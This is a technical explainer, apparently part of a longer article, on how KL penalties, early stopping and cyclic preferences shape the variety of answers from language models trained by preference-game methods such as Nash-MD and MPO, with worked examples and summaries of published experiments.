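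The program returns one equilibrium even if there are many, so a mixed solution doesn't prove that mixing is necessary. To check, we can fix v at one half and maximize the probability of each response in turn. If any response can reach probability 1, always giving it is also an equilibrium. This happens with two tied wordings of "Paris". A missing comparison can create the same situation artificially, because Khalaf and colleagues enter a tie for any pair that nobody has compared. Suppose people would prefer A to both B and C, and B to C, but nobody has compared A with B. Every mixture of A and B will then count as an equilibrium.

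Small errors can also turn a pure equilibrium into a mixed one. Suppose A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by 60 to 40. The equilibrium is to give A every time. If a two-point sampling error reverses the result between A and C, the estimated table has a cycle, and the program returns 83% A, 8% B and 8% C. The effective number of responses rises from 1 to 1.76.

This wrong answer is still a very good policy, since no opponent can beat it more than 50.2% of the time. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) proves that with enough observations of each pair, the equilibrium of the estimated game is close to optimal in the true one. For 20 responses with about 48,000 votes per pair, its argument guarantees with 95% confidence that an opponent can gain at most two percentage points. Even then, the policy may be random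 when the true equilibrium is not, and finding that out can take many more votes. For games with two options per player, the paper shows that the number of observations needed to tell whether a pure equilibrium exists grows as one over the square of the smallest relevant gap.

The same table can predict the equilibrium at the τ the developer used. The penalty makes this prediction less sensitive to errors in the table. If the prediction matches the trained model, setting τ to zero in the calculation shows how much of the variety would remain without the penalty.

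### Retraining with a weaker penalty

Retraining at several smaller values of τ tests the calculation directly. If all the variety comes from the penalty, the effective number of responses should fall towards 1, as in the two-response game. If the game requires mixing, the effective number should settle at its value for the unpenalized mixture. A fall alone doesn't show that the penalty caused all the variety, because the number can also fall when the game requires mixing. For example, if μ gives three responses equally often and the equilibrium is the earlier mixture of 20% curry, 78% lasagne and 2% stew, the effective number falls from 3 to 1.80.

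The variety can seem to settle too early as τ shrinks, because near-ties fade only at very small τ. Retraining from a different μ helps distinguish these near-ties, and exact ties, from a mixed equilibrium. Responses that tie or nearly tie for first place keep roughly the proportions that the new μ gives them, but if the game's only equilibrium is a mixture, both runs approach that mixture.

Weakening the penalty can also reveal responses that the first sample missed. In the cycle with y₄ added, the equilibrium policy gives y₄ about once in 1,200 answers when τ is 0.1, about once in nine when τ is 0.03, and almost every time when τ is 0.01. The developer should therefore sample again after each run and add any new answers to the table.

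However, a weaker penalty also makes it easier for the policy to exploit mistakes in the preference model. If a model settles on one answer at low τ, that answer may be the true majority winner, or it may be one that only the preference model rates highly. People can tell which by comparing that answer with the ones it replaced.

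## Which source each training algorithm preserves

Retraining with a smaller τ is a useful test only if training approaches the equilibrium for that τ. Training methods are designed to reach different equilibria, and some produce a model far from the intended one. Most of these differences come from how each method uses KL divergence.

### Two uses of KL divergence

Many of the methods build on *mirror descent*, which improves a policy in small steps. Write π_t for the policy after t steps. In the plain version, the next policy is the π that maximizes

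η P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π, π_t),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. By the same algebra that led to the fixed-point formula, the solution is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ).

The KL term here limits how far the policy can move in one step. It doesn't hold the policy near its starting point, because its reference policy moves too. It also leaves the target of training unchanged. In an unregularized equilibrium, every response the policy gives has the same win rate, so the update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the policy unchanged for any η.

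A lasting penalty toward a fixed μ does change the target. Mirror descent on the penalized game gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ).

If the policy stops changing, π_{t+1} equals π_t, so the learning rate cancels and the update rule becomes the fixed-point formula for the regularized equilibrium, which still contains τ.

### Nash-MD keeps the reference policy fixed

Munos and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Nash-MD that changes the opponent in this update. Each step begins by combining the current policy with μ:

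π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−η_tτ) μ(y)^(η_tτ).

This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. The learning rate η_t can differ from step to step. The algorithm then finds each response's win rate against the mixture and updates the policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) exp( η_t P(y ≻ π_t^μ) ).

In the earlier cycle of three responses, each win probability is 2/3. Here τ = 0.1, and μ assigns the responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Munos and colleagues set η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), so the first learning rate is 10 and the first mixture is μ. The win rates against μ are 0.500, 0.383 and 0.617. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(10 × win rate) and rescaling gives a policy of 0.69, 0.03 and 0.28. The next step gives 0.67, 0.03 and 0.30, and the regularized equilibrium is 0.63, 0.07 and 0.30.

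To measure progress, let D_t be the KL divergence of the regularized equilibrium from π_t. Munos and colleagues prove that

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_tτ) D_t + 2η_t².

The pull toward μ shrinks the old divergence, and the last term is the cost of taking a step of finite size. The comparisons with the mixture add nothing to the divergence, because no policy can beat the regularized equilibrium in the penalized game. With their learning rates, the result after T steps is

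D_T ≤ 8 / (τ²(T+1)).

The proof is by induction. The D_0 term drops out in the first step, so D_1 is at most 2/τ², which is within the bound. If the bound holds for D_t, then D_{t+1} is at most (8/τ²)[t/((t+1)(t+2)) + 1/(t+2)²]. The sum in brackets is less than 1/(t+2), so the bound also holds for D_{t+1}.

This guarantee applies to the *last iterate*, the final policy of the run. Many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the *average iterate*, the mixture of all policies produced during the run, approaches an equilibrium. The bound also doesn't depend on how rare any response is under μ, so it is no weaker for long responses.

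The bound is loose, however. At τ = 0.1, it guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps, and dividing τ by ten multiplies that number by 100. In the cycle example, the true divergence has already fallen to 0.017 after two steps, while the bound is 267.

If the learning rate stays constant, the inequality guarantees only that the divergence falls to about 2η/τ. A gap can remain because the policy settles on the best penalized reply to the mixture, not to itself. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD converged quickly but stopped short of the equilibrium.

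The neural-network version has a similar gap because it fixes the weight of μ in the mixture. The policy plays against itself at a weight of 0 and always against μ at a weight of 1. In the cycle example, a weight of 1 leads to a policy with probabilities 0.69, 0.03 and 0.28, whose effective number of responses is 2.03, compared with 2.30 at the equilibrium. Weights from 0.125 to 0.375 did best in the summarization experiments. The network also approximates the mixture by combining the two models' predictions one token at a time, which doesn't produce exactly the same distribution over whole responses.

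### Moving the reference policy

A method can also start with a penalty toward μ and then change the reference policy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, aim for the unregularized equilibrium because they argue that the regularized one doesn't accurately reflect people's preferences. Their method, MPO, first solves the game with a penalty toward μ. Each later round solves it again with a penalty toward the previous round's solution. They prove that the rounds converge to an unregularized equilibrium, and that every round brings the policy closer to one unless it has already reached one.

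The effect is easiest to see in the earlier game in which people prefer A to B with probability 0.8. Each round adds 0.3/τ to log(π(A)/π(B)), so n rounds at strength τ give the same policy as one round at τ/n. The table shows this game with an even μ, next to the three-response cycle, with τ = 0.1 and each round solved exactly:

| Rounds completed | Probability of B | Probabilities in the cycle | Effective number in the cycle |
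|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (μ itself) | 0.5 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.63, 0.07, 0.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.36, 0.10, 0.54 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 2.64 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 |

Moving the reference policy removes the variety that came from the penalty and restores the variety that the cycle requires. But responses that do as well as one another against every opponent keep their proportions from the original μ, as they do when τ shrinks.

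Developers can't easily tell when a round has reached its equilibrium, so Wang and colleagues replace the reference policy after a fixed number of steps. They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, for three rounds on safety prompts and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one round, 69.9% after two and 79.5% after three. Keeping the reference policy fixed gave worse results, which supports replacing it. However, the win rate was still climbing when training stopped, so the final model may have been well short of the unregularized equilibrium.

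The same distinction exists in research on games such as poker. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes Regularized Nash Dynamics, an algorithm that periodically resets its reference policy and converges to an equilibrium of the original game. Magnetic Mirror Descent, which MPO builds on, keeps its reference policy fixed and has a convergence guarantee only for the quantal response equilibrium.

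Some methods with a moving reference policy still keep the penalty toward μ. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) uses two KL terms in each round, one toward the original μ and one toward the policy from the previous round. Once the policy stops changing between rounds, the moving term has no effect but the penalty toward μ remains, so the method targets the regularized equilibrium. The moving term is included for stability, because the paper's analysis suggests that plain self-play can become unstable when the penalty is weak. The paper contrasts this approach with COMAL, which replaces the reference policy itself, as MPO does, and targets the unregularized equilibrium.

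### What other methods aim for

Four more methods differ in whether they keep a penalty toward μ and in which policy their guarantee covers:

| Method | Lasting penalty toward μ | Target equilibrium | Policy with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO) | Yes | Regularized | Last |
| Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) | Yes | Regularized | Average |
| Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO) | Yes | Regularized | Last |
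| Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) | No | Unregularized | Average |

MTPO applies mirror descent on the penalized game to whole conversations. The theoretical version uses both KL terms, but Shani and colleagues dropped the one toward the previous policy when they trained neural networks. Dropping it doesn't change the target, but they expect restoring it would make training more stable. A variant that plays against a mixture with μ, as Nash-MD does, beat ordinary MTPO in 56% of comparisons. Shani and colleagues suggest that a policy playing against itself may become nearly deterministic, making the two conversations being compared too similar for it to learn much from them.

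INPO also uses both KL terms. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, prove that the average policy approaches the regularized equilibrium, but the algorithm returns the last policy, which in their experiments came after only three rounds. Zhou and colleagues credit INPO with a guarantee for the last policy too, but say this guarantee depends on an unverified assumption that the policies never move far from μ.

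At each step, EGPO makes a trial update, finds the win rates against the trial policy, and uses them to update the original policy. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the win rates are exact, the divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks at each step to at most 1 − ητ times its previous value.

EGPO can also provably come close to an unregularized equilibrium without moving μ, if μ is uniform and τ is small enough. To ensure that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time, the theorem sets τ to 0.1 divided by 4 log N, where N is the number of possible responses. For responses of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, τ is about 0.00001. A fine-tuned language model is also far from uniform, so this result has little relevance to ordinary training.

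SPPO is in the table's last row because Tiapkin and colleagues list it among methods for the unregularized game. Wang and colleagues report that SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization have guarantees only for the average policy. Such a guarantee isn't enough to place Direct Nash Optimization in the table, since INPO has one too and still keeps a lasting penalty.

### Stopping early has the same effect as a penalty

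A model can keep variety from μ even if its training has no lasting penalty, because training stops after a finite number of steps. In the game with responses A and B, each step of plain mirror descent adds 0.3η to log(π(A)/π(B)). After T steps from μ,

log( π_T(A) / π_T(B) ) = log( μ(A) / μ(B) ) + 0.3ηT.

The regularized equilibrium has 0.3/τ in place of 0.3ηT, so the two policies are identical when τ = 1/(ηT). For example, training for 20 steps with η = 0.5 gives the same policy as training to convergence with τ = 0.1. If μ gives A and B equal probability, both policies answer B about once in 21 times.

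For any number of responses, multiplying the T updates together gives

π_T(y) ∝ μ(y) exp( ηT P(y ≻ π̄_T) ),

where π̄_T is the average of the policies from π_0 to π_{T−1}. This looks like the fixed-point formula with τ = 1/(ηT), except that the win rates are against the average of the earlier policies and not against π_T itself. With two responses this makes no difference, because A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.3 against any opponent. In a cycle, the win rates depend on the opponent, so stopping early and adding a penalty generally give different policies.

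Varied answers from a model trained without a lasting penalty therefore don't show that the game requires mixing. Longer training helps separate the two explanations. In the game with A and B, increasing the number of steps from 20 to 40 cuts B's share from 4.7% to 0.25%. Near-ties last much longer. In the earlier example with η = 0.5, "Paris" takes about 4,600 steps to become ten times as common as "It's Paris".

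Stopping early also strengthens a penalty that is already there. With a lasting penalty of strength τ, mirror descent from μ in the two-response game reaches the same policy after T steps as full training with a penalty of

τ / (1 − (1 − ητ)^T).

With τ = 0.1, η = 1 and three steps, this comes to 0.37. The policy gives B 31% of the time, compared with 4.7% at the equilibrium for τ = 0.1. A developer's reported τ can therefore understate how strongly the finished model is tied to μ.

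These calculations assume exact win rates, but in real training the model learns only from responses it generates. Nan and colleagues construct a game in which the number of samples INPO needs can grow exponentially in 1/τ. By their bound, at τ = 0.01 the policy has at least a 50% chance of still being far from the equilibrium after nine billion samples. A small τ allows the equilibrium to be far from μ, but a model that starts at μ may almost never generate the responses it needs to learn from to reach that equilibrium.

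### Why the last policy can circle the equilibrium

When the unregularized equilibrium is a mixture, plain mirror descent can fail to reach it however long training lasts. Suppose the policy in the three-response cycle mostly gives y₁. Then y₃, which beats y₁, has the highest win rate and becomes more common. Once the policy mostly gives y₃, y₂ takes over because it beats y₃, and then y₁ returns.

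To see why the circling doesn't die out, write σ for the equilibrium that gives each response a third of the time. Every response has a win rate of one half against σ, so σ has a win rate of one half against every policy. Taking logarithms of the plain update and averaging over σ gives

KL(σ, π_{t+1}) − KL(σ, π_t) = log Z_t − η/2,

where Z_t is the sum of π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) over all responses. The average win rate of π_t against itself is one half, and the exponential function is convex, so log Z_t is at least η/2. The divergence therefore never falls, whatever the learning rate. The last policy can't approach equal thirds unless it started there.

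With very small steps, the divergence stays almost constant and the policy moves around a closed loop. If the three responses start with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, each in turn rises to 80% and later falls to about 3%. Larger steps push the policy outward, toward giving one response nearly every time.

The average policy does approach the equilibrium. For a single response y, the update gives

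log(1/π_{t+1}(y)) − log(1/π_t(y)) = log Z_t − η P(y ≻ π_t).

By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8. Adding up T steps, and using the fact that log(1/π_T(y)) can't be negative, leads to

P(y ≻ π̄_T) ≤ ½ + η/8 + log(1/μ(y)) / (ηT).

With η = 0.1 and 2,000 steps in the cycle example, no response has a win rate above 52.4% against the average policy. More steps with a smaller η bring this upper bound as close to 50% as we like.

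MPO avoids the circling by using win rates against the new policy instead of the old one. Each round solves π_{n+1}(y) ∝ π_n(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_{n+1})/τ), which is otherwise plain mirror descent with η = 1/τ. Repeating the calculation with σ then shows that the divergence never rises. EGPO's trial step approximates the same change. A lasting penalty toward μ also prevents endless circling, but does so by pulling the policy toward one fixed point.

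To deploy the average policy, a developer would have to keep every model from the run and pick one at random for each answer, because averaging the models' weights doesn't average their policies. Zhou and colleagues consider this impractical, and developers normally deploy only the last model.

If the policy is still circling the equilibrium when training stops, users get whatever mixture it had at that point. In the dinner question, it might answer "curry" 80% of the time, and "stew" would then beat its answers 62% of the time. A model saved later might answer "stew" just as often. The deployed model's answers still vary, but not in the equilibrium proportions. If training used large steps, each saved model may give nearly the same answer every time, and the mixture exists only across the series of models. Sampling from several saved models would show whether their most common answer keeps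 changing.

The average can also mislead when there is a majority winner, because it includes the early policies, which are still close to μ. In the game with A and B, after 200 steps with η = 0.5 from an even μ, the last policy gives B about once in ten trillion answers, but the average policy gives it about once in 41.

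## How much variety the penalty leaves in trained models

If the reference policy μ gives many responses, so does the regularized equilibrium, but it may give one of them so often that users never see the others. How much variety remains depends on the size of τ relative to the differences between responses in win rate and in log-probability under μ.

### The strength that developers use

In their summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 and settled on 0.008. Suppose a prompt has only two answers, and people prefer A to B 60% of the time. Against any policy, A's win rate is then ten percentage points higher than B's. By the fixed-point formula, the equilibrium odds of A against B are their odds under μ multiplied by e^(0.1/0.008) = e^12.5, or about 270,000. The factor is about 150 at τ = 0.02 and 485 million at τ = 0.005.

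Closer contests leave more variety. If μ gives A and B equally often, the equilibrium at τ = 0.008 is as follows:

| People prefer A to B by | Odds of A against B | Share of B | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1 to 49.9 | 1.13 | 47% | 2.00 |
| 51 to 49 | 3.5 | 22% | 1.70 |
| 52 to 48 | 12 | 7.6% | 1.31 |
| 55 to 45 | 520 | 0.2% | 1.01 |
| 60 to 40 | 270,000 | 0.0004% | 1.00 |

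B keeps a noticeable share only if it loses by about 52 to 48 or less. A preference model can easily be wrong by that much, so its errors may determine which answers remain. The penalty also protects less against such errors at this strength, where an error of one percentage point can shift at most 62.5% of the probability, compared with 5% at τ = 0.1.

A tenfold difference in probability under μ offsets a lead in win rate of only 1.8 percentage points, and whole texts differ by far more than tenfold. Take two 200-token texts, one with a probability of 0.9 under μ for each token and the other with 0.8. The first is 17 billion times as likely under μ, so the second needs a win rate 19 percentage points higher to become equally common. Even if a text of the first kind beats every other response 60% of the time, and the others all tie, it appears only about once in 5,300 answers.

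The result is different for an answer that can be worded in many ways. If μ recommends curry a third of the time, across all wordings, and each of those wordings has a ten-point lead over the other dishes, the trained model will recommend another dish only about once in 130,000 answers.

These figures are for the equilibrium. If training stops early, the model is closer to μ than it would be at the equilibrium for its τ, so the only way to know how much variety a finished model has is to measure it.

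### Variety after self-play

*RSPO* compared how varied a model's responses were after game-based training with and without a penalty. It trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by self-play for three rounds on about 60,000 prompts in total. In each round the model wrote five responses per prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. The paper measured variety with Self-BLEU, calculated on the first 200 tokens of 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. Self-BLEU rises when word sequences from one response recur in the others, so a lower score means more variety. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

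| Penalty | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.758 | 28.5% |
| KL | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 34.2% |
| KL in both directions | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.714 | 35.4% |
| Chi-squared | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.739 | 30.0% |

The third row adds KL(μ, π), which grows when the trained model drops responses that μ gives. The chi-squared penalty punishes large ratios of π to μ more heavily than KL divergence does. All three penalties left the model more varied than training without one, and the ordinary KL penalty left it the most varied. None of them lowered quality on this benchmark, and both KL versions improved it considerably. *RSPO* suggests that the KL penalty helps because μ gives several kinds of good response and the penalty preserves them.

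Self-BLEU compares only wording, so 16 differently phrased recipes for curry would score as varied. The comparison also has no score for the starting model, so it doesn't show whether the penalized model kept μ's variety or exceeded it. The experiment included runs at several penalty strengths, but only response length and win rate were tracked for them. The KL run's penalty strength of 0.5 is not a value of τ, because the training loss also multiplies the win rate by a learning rate.

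None of the experiments described here separates variety due to the penalty from variety that the game requires. To separate them in the self-play experiment, one would need to find which prompts have a majority winner under PairRM's preferences and compare the model's variety on those prompts with its variety on the rest. The run without a penalty can't replace this test, because the last policy from its algorithm, SPPO, may give nearly the same answer every time even where the equilibrium is a mixture.

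*RSPO* also includes a small artificial problem in which many points on a plane are about equally good. Without a penalty, self-play converged on one of them. With a KL(μ, π) penalty toward a uniform reference policy, the samples stayed spread out. A game with this many ties doesn't require a single answer, so the convergence must have come from the training process.

### Why single-player results are relevant

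Most measurements of variety come from training with a fixed reward and no opponent. They are relevant to preference games because the win rate against an opponent that never changes is also a fixed reward, so the penalized best policy has the same form in both cases. In the single-player setting, β is the strength of the penalty. Without an opponent that adapts, a cycle can't force the policy to mix, so any variety left at the end comes from the starting model, through the penalty, through ties or because training stopped early.

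Training without a penalty can break ties between equally good responses. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analysed a model that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. They considered two common training methods: REINFORCE, which makes a sampled option more likely in proportion to its reward, and GRPO, which samples a group of options and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They proved that without a penalty, and with small enough steps, both methods lead the model to choose one good option every time. Sampling a good option makes it more likely to be sampled again, so small chance differences early in training grow. Exact mirror descent avoids this because it updates every response at once.

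Dang and colleagues proved that under REINFORCE with a KL penalty toward the starting policy, the good options keep their starting proportions, as tied responses do in the regularized equilibrium. The penalty therefore prevents the collapse but does not make the good options more evenly spread than they were at the start.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, observed both outcomes in a very small language model, a one-layer transformer. They trained it to write out paths between pairs of points in a network of 100 points, then counted the different correct paths in 100 samples for the same pair. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, then kept losing variety until it gave only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs fell as variety shrank. With stronger penalties, the final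 model gave more paths but was less accurate on the training pairs.

The theory gives a formula much like the one for the regularized equilibrium. At each step along a path, the probability of a next point is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(v/β), where v is the chance that the path turns out valid. That chance depends on the model's own later choices, so the solution is again a fixed point. The one exception the theorem allows is that a next point may have probability zero. The exact penalized optimum would never exclude a point that the starting model can produce, but training can, because a point's probability can't recover if the model never samples it.

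### Strong penalties on two tasks

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoided the problem of counting rewordings as variety. They built five sets of problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or reaching a target number by arithmetic. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it gives. Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. It is 0 if the model always gives the same solution, and 0.9 if it divides its correct answers evenly among ten.

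The first experiments used no KL penalty. For Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, variety fell in 14 of 15 combinations of task and training method. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way, and afterwards as few as 22. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B lost about 99% of its variety on average. Its eight responses to a Python problem contained 7.99 different texts on average before training and exactly one afterwards. Every correct program earns the same reward, so the reward did not favor one correct program over another.

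Sampling more randomly did not bring the lost solutions back. When d'Aliberti and colleagues raised the temperature to as much as twice its normal value, which evens out the probabilities of the next token, two correct graph colourings still differed at most 2.1% of the time.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with KL penalties of six strengths, from β = 0.001 to 0.3. The effect of the strongest differed sharply between PantryPlan, a planning task with a limited set of ingredients, and MathIR, a set of algebra problems that a model can solve by different sequences of steps. Success here means that at least one of eight answers is correct:

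| Task | Variety without penalty | Variety at β = 0.3 | Success without penalty | Success at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.000 | 0.931 | 0.53 | 0.825 |
| MathIR | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.46 | 0.207 |

The success rates without a penalty are averages of only two runs, but the differences are large. On PantryPlan, the penalty preserved nearly all of the starting model's variety score of 0.91, and the model also succeeded more often. On MathIR, the penalty preserved little variety and cut success by more than half. Even such a small model could learn the algebra, since it succeeded on 82% of the MathIR problems when it was trained repeatedly and equally on one stored example of each solution it had found, though its variety was only 0.039.

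The formula for the penalized optimum suggests why a strong penalty can reduce success so much. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a penalty of β = 0.3 lets the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of at most e^(1/0.3), or about 28. A model that starts out right half the time can reach 97%, but one that starts out right 1% of the time can reach only 22%. So a penalty that preserves variety in a capable starting model also preserves the mistakes of a weak one. On average across the three tasks where d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure the starting model's variety, stronger penalties kept more variety and reduced success.

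These penalties are also much stronger than the one Munos and colleagues chose. Win rates and the 0-or-1 reward span the same range, so the penalty strengths are roughly comparable, and 0.3 is about 37 times 0.008. The high variety on PantryPlan is therefore poor evidence that a penalty of ordinary strength would preserve much variety. The same penalty may preserve more in a preference game, however, because good answers to an open question often differ by only a few points in win rate, while a correct solution and a wrong one differ by the full range of the reward.

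Leading commercial models also give few different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the first three of their five difficulty levels. The models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, but two correct answers to the same question gave different solutions only 23% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight answers to each of 128 difficult graph problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, and 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same colouring. These models differ from one another in many ways besides any penalty used in training, so we can't tell from these figures why their answers vary so little.

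### Whether the penalty only delays collapse

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing expected reward itself drives a model toward one answer. In their view, a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing its cause, and it needs careful tuning.

Their argument concerns gradient ascent on the logits. Let p(y) be the probability of an answer, and let a(y) be its reward minus the policy's average reward. For two answers y and y', they prove that

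rate of change of log( p(y) / p(y') ) = p(y) a(y) − p(y') a(y').

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and earn 1 each, and a wrong answer has probability 0.2 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both correct answers. The right side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the more common correct answer gains probability relative to the other, although both are equally good. This gap reinforces itself because an answer that becomes more common gets a larger update.

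Sinha and colleagues identify a real cause of lost variety, which operates even without chance in sampling, but they go too far in calling collapse inevitable under any optimization algorithm. Mirror descent maximizes the same expected reward, yet it multiplies the probabilities of both correct answers by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 5 to 3. Even in gradient ascent, the effect weakens as the wrong answer disappears, because a approaches zero for both correct answers. If every answer earns the same reward from the start, the exact gradient is zero.

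A KL penalty changes where gradient ascent ends as well as how fast it gets there. It replaces each answer's reward with r(y) − β log(p(y)/μ(y)), which falls as the answer becomes more common relative to μ. The common answer stops gaining probability when these penalized rewards are equal, which happens only when p(y) is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/β). In the example, if μ gives the two correct answers in the ratio 5 to 3, training ends with them in that ratio for any β above zero.

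One experiment by Sinha and colleagues appears to contradict this. An agent moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, and GRPO put most of its probability on one region even with an entropy bonus, which in effect penalizes departures from a uniform policy. The bonus may have been too weak for the length of training. It may also have rewarded random moves rather than random destinations. More routes lead to some regions than to others, so an agent can vary its route a great deal while almost always ending in the same region.

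The proposed remedy divides each answer's reward by how often the model gives that answer. In the ideal case, the final probabilities are then proportional to the rewards. Equally good answers become equally common even if μ gave one of them a much higher probability, which a KL penalty can't achieve. But worse answers also remain common. If the only two answers have rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the model still gives the worse one 40% of the time.

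When answers are not equally good, the objection has more force. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group responses into strategies, meaning sets of responses that training makes more or less likely together. In tests on mathematics problems, these sets largely matched different solution methods. They proved that under a fixed KL penalty, the best strategy takes as close to all the probability as one likes once its lead in reward is large enough relative to β. For KL divergence, the formula for the optimum shows how large a lead is sufficient. If μ gives the best strategy with probability m, its share is at least 1 − ε whenever

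lead / β ≥ log( (1 − ε)(1 − m) / (ε m) ).

If μ uses a strategy a quarter of the time, the right side is 5.7 for that strategy to reach 99%. The same bound holds for a preference game if we use win rates against the equilibrium policy as the rewards. At τ = 0.008, a strategy reaches 99% if its win rate is 4.6 percentage points higher than every other strategy's. A user who asked the question 50 times would then probably see only that strategy.

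Huang and colleagues also report that GRPO with a KL penalty was among five training recipes whose accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose and later dropped abruptly. They attribute the drops to the loss of usable strategies. The penalized run shows that adding a penalty doesn't guarantee stable training, but one run isn't enough to conclude that every penalty would fail, since the theorem's result depends on β.

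A penalty also preserves μ's proportions only if training rewards equally good answers equally. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested this in an artificial problem with 100 actions, of which two separate groups of 25 were equally good. They compared GRPO with a KL penalty to self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees one of the model's own correct answers and then scores the model's other answers. At every strength they tried, GRPO kept using both groups, while self-distillation collapsed onto one. More of the examples came from the group that the model already favoured, and the copy gave higher scores to answers that resembled the example.

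Preference models could introduce the same bias into a game if they slightly favour familiar answers. At τ = 0.008, an advantage of 0.55 percentage points for the more familiar of two equally good answers is enough to double its odds.

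## Whether either source reflects how people's preferences divide

Developers often want varied answers because people disagree, but a model's answers can vary without reflecting that disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims: presenting the range of views people hold, answering faithfully from a perspective the user picks, and giving each response as often as it occurs in some population. Only the last, distributional pluralism, requires random answers. A model could meet the first by always replying "curry, lasagne and stew would all work", even though its answers would have zero entropy.

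Under the distributional aim, if 60% of people favour a response, the model should give it 60% of the time.

### Two responses and a divided population

If 60% of people prefer A to B, the unregularized equilibrium is to give A every time, because a majority prefers A. The equilibrium is the same if 51% or 99% prefer A.

With a KL penalty, B keeps some probability. A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's against any policy, so if μ is uniform, the equilibrium odds of A against B are e^(0.1/τ). These odds are 60 to 40 only when τ = 0.1/log 1.5, or about 0.247. For an 80 to 20 split, the difference in win rate is 0.3 and τ has to be 0.3/log 4, or about 0.216, so no single τ matches both splits.

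For moderate splits the mismatch is small. At τ = 0.247 the equilibrium is as follows:

| People who prefer A | Share of A in the answers |
|---|---|
| 51% | 51% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 100% | 88% |

The error is worst near unanimity, where a response that nobody prefers still makes up 12% of the answers.

The size of τ and the choice of μ matter more. A τ of 0.247 is about 31 times the value Munos and colleagues settled on, and at their value a 60 to 40 split gives B almost no probability. A language model's μ is also never uniform. If μ gives A 90% of the time, the equilibrium at τ = 0.247 gives it 93% of the time, and no τ produces 60 to 40, because training only moves the policy further towards A. If μ gives A 10% of the time, the equilibrium at τ = 0.247 gives it 14% of the time, and τ would have to be 0.038 to produce 60 to 40. To match how preferences divide,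 a developer would need a different τ for each prompt, and for some prompts none would work.

### Favourites and weights in a cycle

When the game itself requires mixing, the probabilities don't follow the number of people who favour each response either, as the three-types example of Munos and colleagues showed. Suppose people rank the three dishes like this:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
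|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Curry | Lasagne | Stew |
| 35% | Lasagne | Stew | Curry |
| 20% | Stew | Curry | Lasagne |

Curry beats lasagne by 65 to 35, lasagne beats stew by 80 to 20, and stew beats curry by 55 to 45. The leads over an even split are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05, so by the three-cycle formula the unregularized equilibrium is 60% curry, 10% lasagne and 30% stew. Lasagne has far more supporters than stew but appears a third as often, because its probability is proportional to stew's narrow lead over curry, a comparison that doesn't involve lasagne.

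Suppose that 4% of the population moves from the first group to the third. Lasagne is still the favourite of 35% of people, but its probability rises from 10% to 18%. Stew gains supporters, but its probability stays at 30%.

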